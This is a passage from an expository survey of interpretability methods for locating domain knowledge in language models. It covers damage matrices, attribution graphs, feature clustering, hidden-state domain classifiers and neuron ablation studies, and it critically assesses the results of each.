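A damage matrix tests the sets by removing each one and measuring how much accuracy the model loses in every domain. Here is an invented example, in percentage points, with a random set as a control.

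| Neurons removed | Medical questions | Arithmetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical set | 30 | 6 |
| Arithmetic set | 14 | 45 |
| Random set of the same size | 2 | 3 |

Comparisons are safest within a column, where the numbers concern the same questions. Removing the medical set lowers the score on medical questions by 30 points, compared with 14 for the arithmetic set and 2 for a random set. Removing the arithmetic set likewise causes the largest loss on arithmetic questions, so both sets are selective.

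The arithmetic set still matters for medicine, since removing it lowers the medical score by 12 points more than removing random neurons does. Removing the medical set lowers the arithmetic score by only 3 points more than removing random neurons does. This asymmetry may arise because some medical questions require calculation, while few calculations require medical knowledge. Or the arithmetic set may contain more general-purpose neurons. The researcher could check this by removing the arithmetic set and measuring the effect on history questions, which require no calculation.

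Interpreting the matrix requires assuming that removing a set of neurons removes only that domain's contribution. If the researcher sets the neurons to zero, some of the 30 points may come from pushing later layers into unfamiliar states. Damage can also go undetected when scores start close to chance, as in Le and Li's Chinese exams.

### The choice of what to corrupt

The sets also depend on which part of the input the researcher changed. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of each fact. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added it to the words that express the relation, such as "is in downtown" in the prompt about the Space Needle. This left the landmark's name intact but removed much of the information about which of its properties the model should give.

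*Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,207 facts in GPT-2 XL, the model that Meng and colleagues used. The late site at the end of the prompt remained, but at the last corrupted token, restoring the attention outputs of the middle layers had a strong effect, whereas MLPs had dominated when the noise was on the subject. Holding attention at its corrupted values also made a large difference in layers 10 to 20. The paper concludes that the traced location changes with the perspective, and that tracing from a single perspective is not enough to determine where a model stores a fact.

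They also conclude that attention stores knowledge of relations. The traces don't establish this, since a trace shows where information passes during a run. Word position may also explain some of the contrast. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where attention had the larger effect even in the original traces.

Wei and colleagues also edited facts from both sides, the relation and the object. If an edit changes the relation between Lyon and Manila to "twin city", the model should answer "Manila" when asked for Lyon's twin city. After such edits with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new relation a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, but it did the same for the matching object in only 28 percent. Changing one side of a fact doesn't seem to reliably change the other.

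Two researchers may therefore find different components using sets that both deserve the label "medical", if one builds the set by changing the name of the drug and the other by changing the question from the dose to the side effects.

### The problem of a single input

The procedure so far maps tasks by averaging over many inputs. To find which domains a model used on one dose question, an auditor could score the neurons on that question alone and compare the top ones with the sets already found for each domain. Suppose that, of the top 1,000 neurons, 150 are in the medical set, 210 are in the arithmetic set and 40 of these are in both. This wouldn't mean the answer is 15 percent medicine and 21 percent arithmetic, because the counts aren't weighted by how much each neuron matters, 40 neurons are counted twice, and 680 have no label.

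Another approach is to label the parts of the computation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one predicted token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to construct one.

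Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the method replaces them with features. An auxiliary network called a cross-layer transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs with only a few features active at a time. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it.

For the prompt under study, they hold the attention weights at their actual values and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, and the graph gives it as

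*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source feature *s*, and *w* sums the strengths of all the direct paths from *s* to the target feature *t*. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 toward a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. Adding up all such contributions gives the target's total input, and the target becomes active if the total is above its threshold. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

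### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, but the model might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers grouped related features by hand and found a group for Texas, although the word doesn't appear in the prompt. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

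They then tested these groups in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

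For one input, this analysis is much closer than a causal trace to what an auditor would want. The graph identifies an intermediate step, and the interventions show that the answer depends on it. A similar analysis of the dose question might show whether the model multiplies or recalls a memorised table.

However, it may well fail. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The features may also work differently from the neurons they replace. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a smaller 18-layer model with the features, without error terms, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why an attention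 head selected it. Some of the checks on features are also partly circular, because the intervention fixes activations in the earlier layers, which guarantees that those layers agree with the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Grouping features under labels

Annotating one graph by hand can take one or two hours, so several teams have automated the step. They use different evidence to decide whether two features belong together.

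Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by their role in the graph. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they compute how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. They cluster neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models then describe each cluster. To score a description, another model uses it to predict these contributions. For eight groups from prompts like the Dallas one, the automatic descriptions scored about as well as human ones on input contributions, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78, and better on output contributions, at 0.81 versus 0.65. But the researchers choose the number of clusters by hand, so they still decide how finely the method divides the computation.

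In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have a language model describe each feature and then group the descriptions. They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with 100 questions of the Dallas type, and in 97 of them it found a group for the unnamed state or country. Switching these groups off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activation raised it. For arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found, which is discouraging for the dose question.

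The topic of a prompt can be a poor guide to which domains of knowledge the model uses. In one of their examples, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many features for rivers and streams were active although the sentence is about a road. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few extra prompts about the same concepts. Suppose a feature peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt. In the extra prompts it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital", so fixed rules name it "Say (capital)". For the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. These groups carried about 53 percent of the influence from input to output,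 compared with 30 percent for a graph that people annotated.

The test of the groups was to suppress the features for one state and amplify those for another. Across 2,450 pairs of states, the answer changed to the intended capital 72.8 percent of the time. The rate was 0.7 percent for random features from the same layers and 4.2 percent for features picked only for their influence in the graph. The success rate was 77.8 percent for questions about the author of a character, 41.7 percent for the founder of a company, and 18.9 percent for the first name of a painter.

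These figures count the best of seven combinations of features for each pair. Where the default strength failed, Birardi and Paulo searched for a better one. They ran a similar search for the controls, so the comparison is reasonable. But the full combination of city, state and capital features was best for only 15 percent of the pairs. The groups contain relevant features, but a researcher can't tell from the labels in advance which groups to change or by how much.

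A graph from a single prompt is also noisy. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a way to reduce the noise by keeping the fact fixed, varying the wording, and discarding features whose effect changes direction. It then pools each feature's scores Φ over *m* prompts with

((1/*m*) Σ Φ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = ½, the pooled score favours features that recur across prompts. A feature that scores 1 on each of four prompts gets a pooled score of 1, while one that scores 4 on a single prompt and 0 on the rest gets 0.25. With ρ = 2, the first feature still gets 1, but the second gets 2. The pooled score should be more reliable, but it applies to the fact across several wordings instead of to a single input.

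### Features that are active together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features without computing influence. They ran Gemma 2 2B on short prompts and recorded the five most active sparse-autoencoder features for each token and layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After dropping features active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text, they treated each connected cluster as a candidate for a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as capital city.

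For a prompt about the capital of China, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. With the China cluster set to zero, the leading answers were capitals of other countries, "Madrid" at 39 percent and "Warsaw" at 10 percent. With the capital-city cluster set to zero instead, the leading answers were words such as "the" and "China", none above 12 percent.

The next step was to suppress one cluster and amplify another. Replacing China with Nigeria changed the answer to "Abuja", and replacing capital city with language as well changed it to "English". The table gives the average percentage of attempts that produced the intended answer. The concepts are countries, words to translate or verbs to transform, and the relations include capital city, French translation and past tense.

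| Clusters replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96 | 75 | 48 |
| Relation | 93 | 98 | 23 |
| Both | 90 | 64 | 19 |

Whole clusters did better than their most important single feature, which scored 83, 83 and 75 percent on country facts, so knowledge of a country seems to be spread over several features. The results for verbs were much weaker, and steering to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense failed every time when only the relation was replaced. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle these relations.

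The labels needed a lot of human judgement. None of the clusters from prompts about Spain had a feature description that mentioned Spain, and some clusters for translation languages had descriptions about programming. Deng and colleagues therefore chose the clusters by hand, with different rules for different tasks. For country facts, they chose clusters partly by the effect of removing them. This makes the later success in steering less surprising, although they tested steering with new prompt wordings.

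They also measured how removing clusters affected other questions, which gives a damage matrix based on real measurements. The model answered every question correctly before the removals, and the numbers in the matrix show how many percentage points of accuracy it lost.

| Clusters removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Word translation | 0 | 17 | 0 |
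| Verb forms | 27 | 36 | 37 |

Deng and colleagues left out questions that overlapped with the removed clusters, so the zero in the top left corner means that removing one country's cluster left facts about other countries intact. It doesn't mean that the country clusters are unimportant. Removing the verb clusters harmed translation almost as much as it harmed verb forms, so "verb" is a poor description of what those clusters do.

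### From labelled concepts to weighted domains

A causal trace shows concepts such as "Texas", "China" and "capital city", while a domain map of one input would list domains with weights, such as 60 percent medicine and 30 percent arithmetic. To turn a trace into a map, a researcher needs a rule that assigns features to domains. In the dose question, a feature for "per kilogram" could count as medicine, arithmetic or physics. The researcher has to set the rule before seeing the graph, because a rule chosen afterward can be made to support almost any list.

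*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to sort feature descriptions by keyword. Its categories concern the form of a text, such as punctuation, grammar and markup, yet a high proportion of one group of features matched several categories and counted as mixed. A keyword rule for academic subjects would have the same problem, and it would also carry over any mistakes in the descriptions, such as the missing mentions of Spain.

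Activations alone can't determine the weights. Suppose a medical feature *a* and an arithmetic feature *b* have equal activations on every prompt observed, and the output is always twice that value. The model may be computing 2*a*, 2*b* or 5*a* − 3*b*. Removing *a* would lower the output by 2*a* in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it by 5*a* in the third. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction they never take in the data, the observations are compatible with any effect. A researcher with access to the model can avoid this ambiguity by carrying out the intervention.

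The weights in a domain map should predict the effects of interventions. Suppose the logit for the correct answer, 300, is 5.0 above the logit for a wrong answer, and the map assigns 60 percent of this gap to medicine and 30 percent to arithmetic. Suppressing the medical features should then lower the gap by about 3.0, and suppressing the arithmetic features should lower it by about 1.5. If suppressing the arithmetic features lowers it by 4.0, the weights are wrong, even if the labels look sensible.

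Percentages may not be the right way to express the answer. If the model multiplies a remembered rule by the child's weight, losing either the rule or the multiplication could remove the whole gap of 5.0, and no two percentages that add up to 100 can predict both results. If the model also has a memorised dosing table, suppressing either the calculation or the table alone might change nothing. A more accurate report would give the effect of removing each domain alone and of removing them together, without forcing the effects to add up.

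As of October 2026, no published method seems to provide both the rule and the test for a single input, though one may exist because work on grouping features is moving quickly. Birardi and Paulo come closest, with fixed rules for naming groups and thousands of interventions to check them. But their groups are concepts such as "Texas" rather than domains, and their test checks whether the answer changed to the intended one, not whether a group's weight predicts the size of its effect.

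## Reading the domain from hidden states

A model produces hidden states for every input, so perhaps a researcher could read the domain from them without tracing. The model processes a question once, and a classifier compares the resulting hidden states with those of questions from known domains. This requires no damaged runs or minimal pairs. It also gives a result for a single question, which is where the causal methods have the most trouble.

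### One curve for each question

In April 2025, researchers mostly from Microsoft made a detailed case for this approach in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*. They studied four generative models: Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The main questions they gave the models came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. They picked 30 of these at random, with 7,358 questions in total, and grouped them into mathematics, biomedicine, law and humanities.

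For each question, they took the hidden state of the last token after every layer and computed how widely its entries spread around their mean:

σ = √( (1/*d*) Σ (*h*ᵢ − mean)² )

Here *d* is the number of entries. Phi-3-mini has 32 layers, so each question becomes a curve of 32 numbers. Questions from the same domain tended to have similar curves. In Llama2-7B the domains were harder to tell apart, and only law stood out at first glance. DeBERTa, an encoder model that reads text in both directions, showed no clear pattern.

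The Microsoft team then tested the curves on other data and models. They added questions from specialised datasets, such as school mathematics problems and medical entrance exams, and compared four sources for each of mathematics, medicine and law. In Phi-3-mini, the curves varied with the source up to about layer 16, especially for law, and were stable after that. The team also examined versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama2 that other developers had fine-tuned (trained further on narrower material). The domains mostly stayed separate, although they overlapped more in a medical version of Llama2. The team concluded that the curves reflect the domain and depend little on prompt style.

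### The gain from choosing a model

As a practical test, the Microsoft team used hidden states to choose a model for each question. They assigned mathematics to a version of Phi-3-mini fine-tuned on mathematics, biomedicine to a medical version, and law and humanities to the original. They trained a small neural network to recognise the domain from the hidden states of 4,000 MMLU questions, then used it to choose a version for each new question. The baseline always used the version assigned to the question's domain. The table gives accuracy in percent.

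| Questions | Assigned version | Version picked from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.3 | 66.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.0 | 56.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| USMLE (medicine) | 22.8 | 24.1 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | 48.7 | 49.2 |
| Average | 35.2 | 39.5 |

The team reports this as a 12.3 percent improvement, which is relative to the baseline. The absolute gain is 4.3 percentage points. About 95 percent of it comes from the two mathematics datasets, and the average gain on the other four is 0.3 points.

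Recognising the domain can't explain the gain. A classifier that labelled every question correctly would send all of GSM8K to the mathematics version and score 40.0, the same as the baseline. To reach 56.0, the network must have sent many mathematics questions to other versions. A DeBERTa classifier that worked from the text scored within 1.5 points of the baseline on every dataset, as we would expect from nearly perfect labels.

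The researchers point out that a fine-tuned model isn't always the best one in its own field. The hidden states may have helped predict which version would answer correctly. Or the mathematics version may have been a poor choice for these questions, and the network's mistakes happened to help. The score from always using the original Phi-3-mini would help decide between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include it.

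### What the controls cover

The datasets differ in format as well as domain, and the curves come from the last token, where format matters most. The MMLU prompts end with "Answer:", the GSM8K prompts end with "A:", and those from a third mathematics source end with the problem itself. In the paper's comparison within MMLU, the questions all follow the same template, so the template can't explain the separation between the four domains. The specialised datasets extend the result to other formats, but each has its own template, so template and questions vary together. Testing the same questions in several templates would separate their effects. The Microsoft team acknowledge that the clusters might not generalise to other datasets with the same domain label.

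Reducing a layer to one number also discards most of the information. The hidden states (3, −3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, −3) have no nonzero entry in common, yet both have a spread of 2.12. A hidden state in Mistral-7B has 4,096 entries, so a curve can stay the same under a new prompt while almost all of those entries change. The routing experiment avoids this problem because its classifier received the full hidden states. But the evidence for robustness to prompts and fine-tuning comes from the curves, so the routing experiment doesn't confirm it.

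None of the controls concerns use, because the researchers never changed a hidden state to see whether the answer changed.

### Boundaries between scientific topics

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, used full hidden states and more uniform texts. They collected abstracts of scientific preprints in computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics, with 14,560 to 20,000 per topic. Abstracts have a similar form in every field, which removes much of the format problem. They ran the abstracts through 11 models with 124 million to 24 billion parameters.

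Two topics are linearly separable if some vector *w* and number *b* make *w* · *h* + *b* positive for every abstract on one topic and negative for every abstract on the other. Separation was usually best in or near the last layer. In Mistral-24B and Llama 3.1-8B, all 15 pairs of topics were separable. In four other models, every pair was separable except computer science and electrical engineering. In the two smallest versions of GPT-2, no pair was separable, but the classifier was still right about 97 percent of the time.

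With enough dimensions, any set of points is separable, however we label it, so Saglam and colleagues left out two topics with fewer than 4,000 abstracts. For random labels, perfect separation becomes unlikely once there are more than about twice as many points as dimensions. Each pair of topics has over 31,000 abstracts, and the largest hidden state has 5,120 entries, so the result reflects a real difference between the topics. The differences between models are harder to interpret because larger models have longer hidden states, which make any split easier. The test also shows only that a boundary exists for these abstracts, not how well it would classify new ones.

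The researchers also masked the rarest words to test whether the separation relied on technical terms. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable when the masking threshold reached 10 percent. The other pairs stayed largely separable up to 50 or 60 percent, although in the researchers' example at 50 percent, a reader can no longer identify the exact field. This is evidence that the separation doesn't depend on just a few keywords. They suggest that syntax and phrasing carry some of the information. If so, the classifier may partly detect how physicists write rather than what a model knows about physics.

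Their one steering experiment doesn't concern topics. They compared questions with and without an instruction to think step by step, and took the difference between the average hidden states:

*v* = mean(*h* with the instruction) − mean(*h* without it)

They then added a multiple of *v* to the hidden state of the last token for 100 questions without the instruction. From reading the outputs, they judged that the models often began to reason step by step. In the published examples, they added the vector at the final layer, where the only remaining step is the conversion into logits. The vector could have made an opening such as "Let's analyze" more likely, and the rest of the answer may have followed from that opening. The experiment is some evidence that this direction can change the style of an answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it follows the instruction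 normally. Their formula could also be applied to steering from physics to biology, but they report no such test.

This doesn't matter for a classifier that filters prompts or chooses a model for each query, because it only has to be accurate. Saglam and colleagues also trained such a filter on the hidden states of Llama 3.1-8B. It sorted prompts into four classes, by whether they were harmful and whether they were disguised, and classified 94 percent of test prompts correctly. But an auditor who wants to know why a model gave a clinical answer needs more than an accurate classifier.

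### Methods from brain imaging

Some researchers have borrowed their experiments from neuroscience. In a typical brain-imaging study, a volunteer alternates between a task and something else, and the researchers look for places where the signal rises and falls in step with the task. Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023), in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied this design to Galactica-125M, a small model for scientific text. GPT-4 wrote prompts on political science, medical imaging, paleontology, archaeology and pathology, along with prompts on unrelated topics. Each experiment alternated eleven unrelated prompts with ten from one field. For each of 259,744 values inside the model, they fitted

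*x*(*t*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · on(*t*)

where on(*t*) is 1 while the model responds to a prompt from the field and 0 otherwise. A value counted as active if it followed this pattern closely enough to pass a strict significance test. Successive tokens from one prompt aren't independent, which can make chance patterns look significant, but very few values passed when both sets of prompts were on random topics.

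Nencka and colleagues repeated the experiments five times with new prompts. They held out one repetition and, for each field, kept the values that were active in at least three of the other four. When they tested each field in the held-out repetition, that field's own set always had the largest share of active values, so they could identify all five fields. Medical imaging and pathology had the largest overlap in active values. The method therefore finds parts of the network that respond selectively to a field, and it finds them again with new prompts. However, it needed a series of prompts to identify a field, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing any part of the model.

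Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis, which needs no domain labels. This method can recover separate voices from several microphones in one room. It treats the recorded activity *X* as a mixture of unknown sources *S*:

*X* = *AS*

The matrix *A* gives the contribution of each neuron to each source, and the neurons with the largest contributions form a functional network. The "neurons" here are the outputs of an MLP, one step after the MLP neurons described earlier. Liu and colleagues analysed news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They extracted ten template networks from pooled texts, then analysed another 100 texts of each kind one at a time to look for matches. They counted two networks as a match if their overlap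 was above 0.2, a level at which they look reasonably similar to the eye.

Liu and colleagues' counts for the four kinds of text add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and 19 in ChatGLM. They think that larger models divide their functions more finely, and that a short text contains too little data to recover the finer networks. Another possibility is that larger models have fewer recurring networks. Others have since used functional networks as fingerprints to compare models, which requires the networks to recur reliably.

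In ablation experiments, Liu and colleagues found that masking certain key networks, usually less than 2 percent of the neurons, significantly impaired performance. When they instead kept these networks and gradually added others, the model matched its original performance with less than a tenth of its MLP neurons. The key networks clearly matter, but they may not be specific to any one domain, since similar networks appeared for different kinds of text. To call a network mathematical, we would want a damage matrix in which removing it harms performance on mathematics more than on news.

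### Dimensions with large values

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, come closer to such a test. They studied single entries of the hidden state, or dimensions, a few of which have far larger values than the rest. Their hypothesis was that these dimensions specialise in domains. For each of the 57 MMLU subjects, they gave a model 50 questions and scored dimension *j* by

*s*ⱼ = average over layers and questions of | average of *h*ⱼ over tokens |

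The researchers called the 100 dimensions with the highest scores the subject's "domain-critical dimensions". They then zeroed Gemma-2-2B's dimensions one at a time, each across all layers, and measured accuracy on 50 other questions per subject. On average, the top 100 included 89 percent of the ten or so dimensions whose removal lowered accuracy the most. Choosing 100 of the model's 2,304 dimensions at random would capture about 4 percent of them.

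A large value is thus a good sign that a dimension matters, but a weaker sign of specialisation, because the score doesn't compare subjects. Roh and colleagues list the top ten dimensions for high school biology and for high school mathematics. Of the 12 distinct dimensions, eight appear on both lists, an overlap of 0.67. One of the shared dimensions responds to words such as "the" and "with", and another to words such as "Answer" and "questions". The top dimension on both lists responds strongly to "biology" in one subject and "mathematics" in the other, but the prompts name the subject in their first line. The dimensions that appear on only one list look more promising. One on the biology list responds to "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and one on the mathematics list responds to digits.

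The most useful control compares removing a subject's own dimension with removing the dimension of the same rank for a randomly chosen other subject. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Rank of the removed dimension | From the same subject | From another subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

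A property of the activations predicts which subject an intervention will harm most, and I know of no comparable result among the studies above. This isn't enough to base a map on, though, because setting a dimension to zero disturbs the model especially strongly when that dimension's normal value is large. The comparison also starts at rank 3, and the contrast could be smaller at the top ranks, where biology and mathematics share their dimensions.

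Roh and colleagues also tried to improve the model's answers by steering. For each subject, they computed a vector *v* from the average hidden state on questions the model got right minus the average on those it got wrong. They then changed each hidden state to

*h* + α(*m* ⊙ *v*)

where α sets the strength and *m* keeps only the subject's critical dimensions. Gemma-2-2B gained 3.1 points on average, compared with 1.5 points when they steered all dimensions, and four other models showed a similar advantage.

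These figures are the best that each method achieved over a range of settings. With 50 test questions per subject, one extra correct answer adds 2 points, so picking the best of several settings would probably produce some gain even if steering did nothing useful. Steering selected dimensions also had one more setting to tune, the number of dimensions. With that number fixed at 100, the method's advantage disappeared (1.47 points compared with 1.51), while with 500 the gain was 2.07. There was no comparison with random dimensions on these questions. Also, *v* points from wrong answers to right ones within a subject, so a gain doesn't show that the dimensions contain knowledge of that subject.

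### From decodable to used

Even if a classifier predicts "medicine" from the hidden states of the dose question, we can't conclude that the model used medical knowledge to answer 300 unless several other things are also true.

The classifier must respond to the domain itself, not to something that accompanies it. MMLU's common template and the masking of technical words both help, but neither rules out differences in style or length. A good check would be to ask the language model how many letters are in "paracetamol". If the classifier returns "medicine", it is detecting the topic of the words rather than the knowledge needed to answer.

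Later parts of the network must also use the information, and the tense experiment of Ravichander and colleagues showed that they may not. The layer where the information appears matters too. Saglam and colleagues found the clearest boundaries near the last layer, where the hidden state mainly determines the next token. The likely next words after a physics abstract differ from those after a biology abstract, which may be enough to separate the topics there. That information affects the output, but it comes too late to help the model recall anything.

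Even if later layers use the label "medicine", the number 300 may not depend on it. The model might use the label only to choose a clinical tone or to add a warning about overdoses. Testing the dependence would require an intervention that measures the effect on the dose itself. The masking experiment by Roh and colleagues measures correct answers, and it supports such a dependence for some dimensions and subjects. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, report that academic subjects are decodable but have no dedicated neurons.

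The inference fails most clearly at the step from a label to knowledge. A person who knows no pharmacology can tell that the dose question is medical. If we replace paracetamol with ibuprofen, the right answer changes from 300 to 200, but the label is still "medicine". To answer both questions correctly, the model must therefore have information about each drug beyond the label. A domain classifier isn't trained to detect that information, because both questions have the same label.

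The classifier's probabilities don't show how much weight to give each domain either. If it returns 70 percent biomedicine and 30 percent mathematics, it is estimating which single label a person gave the question. The dose question may need both domains in full. With a separate yes-or-no classifier for each domain, both could score highly, but the scores would still measure how recognisable each domain is.

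A researcher could test whether the model uses the label by replacing the "medicine" component of a middle-layer hidden state with its value from a legal question. If this worsened medical answers more than legal ones, and more than an equally large change in a random direction did, the model would be using the label. The researcher would still need a minimal pair, such as paracetamol and ibuprofen, to find out whether the model had also retrieved the dosing rule.

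## Whether kinds of reasoning use separate neurons

A classifier can recognise a domain in a model's hidden states even if the model's answer doesn't depend on that information. In August 2026, Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead looked for the neurons that affect a model's answers, then compared these neurons across kinds of reasoning.

Their domains correspond to separate networks in the human brain, which respond to language, formal problems such as arithmetic and computer code, other people's thoughts and feelings, and the behaviour of physical objects. One proposed reason for this division is that a brain saves energy when only a small part is active at a time. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons, so if a model shows a similar division, saving energy can't be the only possible cause. Han and colleagues suggest that separate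 neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other, but did not test this.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Of the 46 tasks, 8 test language, 20 test formal reasoning (9 in arithmetic, 4 in logic, and 7 in code and simple algorithms), 9 test physical reasoning, and 9 test social reasoning. In one language task, the model should continue "The actresses" with "stand" and the paired prompt "The actress" with "stands". In one physical task, the model has to determine whether an object floats or sinks, and in one social task, it has to determine how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition.

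Han and colleagues used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, and dropped any task where it did so in fewer than 60 percent of pairs (guessing would give 25 percent). They scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching, added up its scores over all the pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons that supported the right answer. This left 1,311 neurons per task in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

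They computed the scores only at the last token of the prompt, so the map omits neurons that matter only at earlier tokens. When Meng and colleagues traced how models recall facts, recall depended on MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, so the neurons that retrieve the dosing rule at "paracetamol" might not appear. None of the four domains covers recalled facts anyway.

The researchers assigned each task to the domain whose brain network they expect it to engage. They note that many of these tasks have yet to be compared with brain responses, so the assignments are hypotheses. If some are wrong, the tasks may still fall into four groups inside a language model, but the claim that those groups mirror the brain would be weaker.

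### Overlap and damage

The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 12.9 percent between two tasks from the same domain and 3.0 percent between two tasks from different domains. These are raw values, which Han and colleagues normalised only to draw a diagram. Even the overlap between domains is far above the chance level of about 0.05 percent.

As in the earlier example of medicine and arithmetic, an overlap of about 13 percent means that two tasks in the same domain differ in more than three quarters of their top neurons. This suggests that no fixed block of neurons handles all physical reasoning, for example. Some of the difference may be noise in the method, but the study doesn't report the overlap between two halves of one task's data, which would show how much of it is noise.

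The researchers also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by their overlaps, without using the domain labels. They compared these groups with their own four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.78, so the algorithm recovered most of the structure, although the researchers chose the number of groups.

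To test whether the neurons matter, they took the top neurons for one task and ablated them during another. Suppose the first task is addition and the second is the one about actresses. The model processes "The actresses", but its addition neurons receive the values they would have had for "The actress". If the model still prefers "stand", those neurons contribute little to this piece of grammar. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. (The supplement's figures for individual models average 23.5 and 2.7.)

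| Domain | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Loss on the domain's other tasks (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the averages because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and accounts for two thirds of the comparisons within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points, and the average overlap about 11 percent.

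The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating social neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 points, while ablating neurons from the other domains lowered it by 3.7. Neither this difference nor the one in the table was statistically significant. Social tasks overlapped significantly more with each other than with other tasks, but the causal test does not firmly support a separate social domain.

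The size of the losses also depends on which values replace the neurons' own. Values from the paired input push the model toward a wrong answer, whereas average values mostly just remove information. In Qwen2.5-32B, switching to average values reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 to 8.0 points, within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8, and within social reasoning from 5.6 to 1.9. These losses were still larger than those in other domains, which were about 0.6 points. But a figure such as 25.9 mostly measures how strongly the replaced values can push the model toward a wrong answer, and the model can often answer correctly without the information these neurons normally carry.

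The researchers also looked at longer answers. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band that had spent days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Setting the top 5 percent of language neurons to zero broke the grammar but left the physics correct. Zeroing the physical reasoning neurons instead made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact. The contrast is striking, but it comes from one question.

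### Shared words, formats and answers

Tasks within a domain also share vocabulary. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. If neurons respond to these words, the tasks could form the same groups even if the model had no separate ways of reasoning about them.

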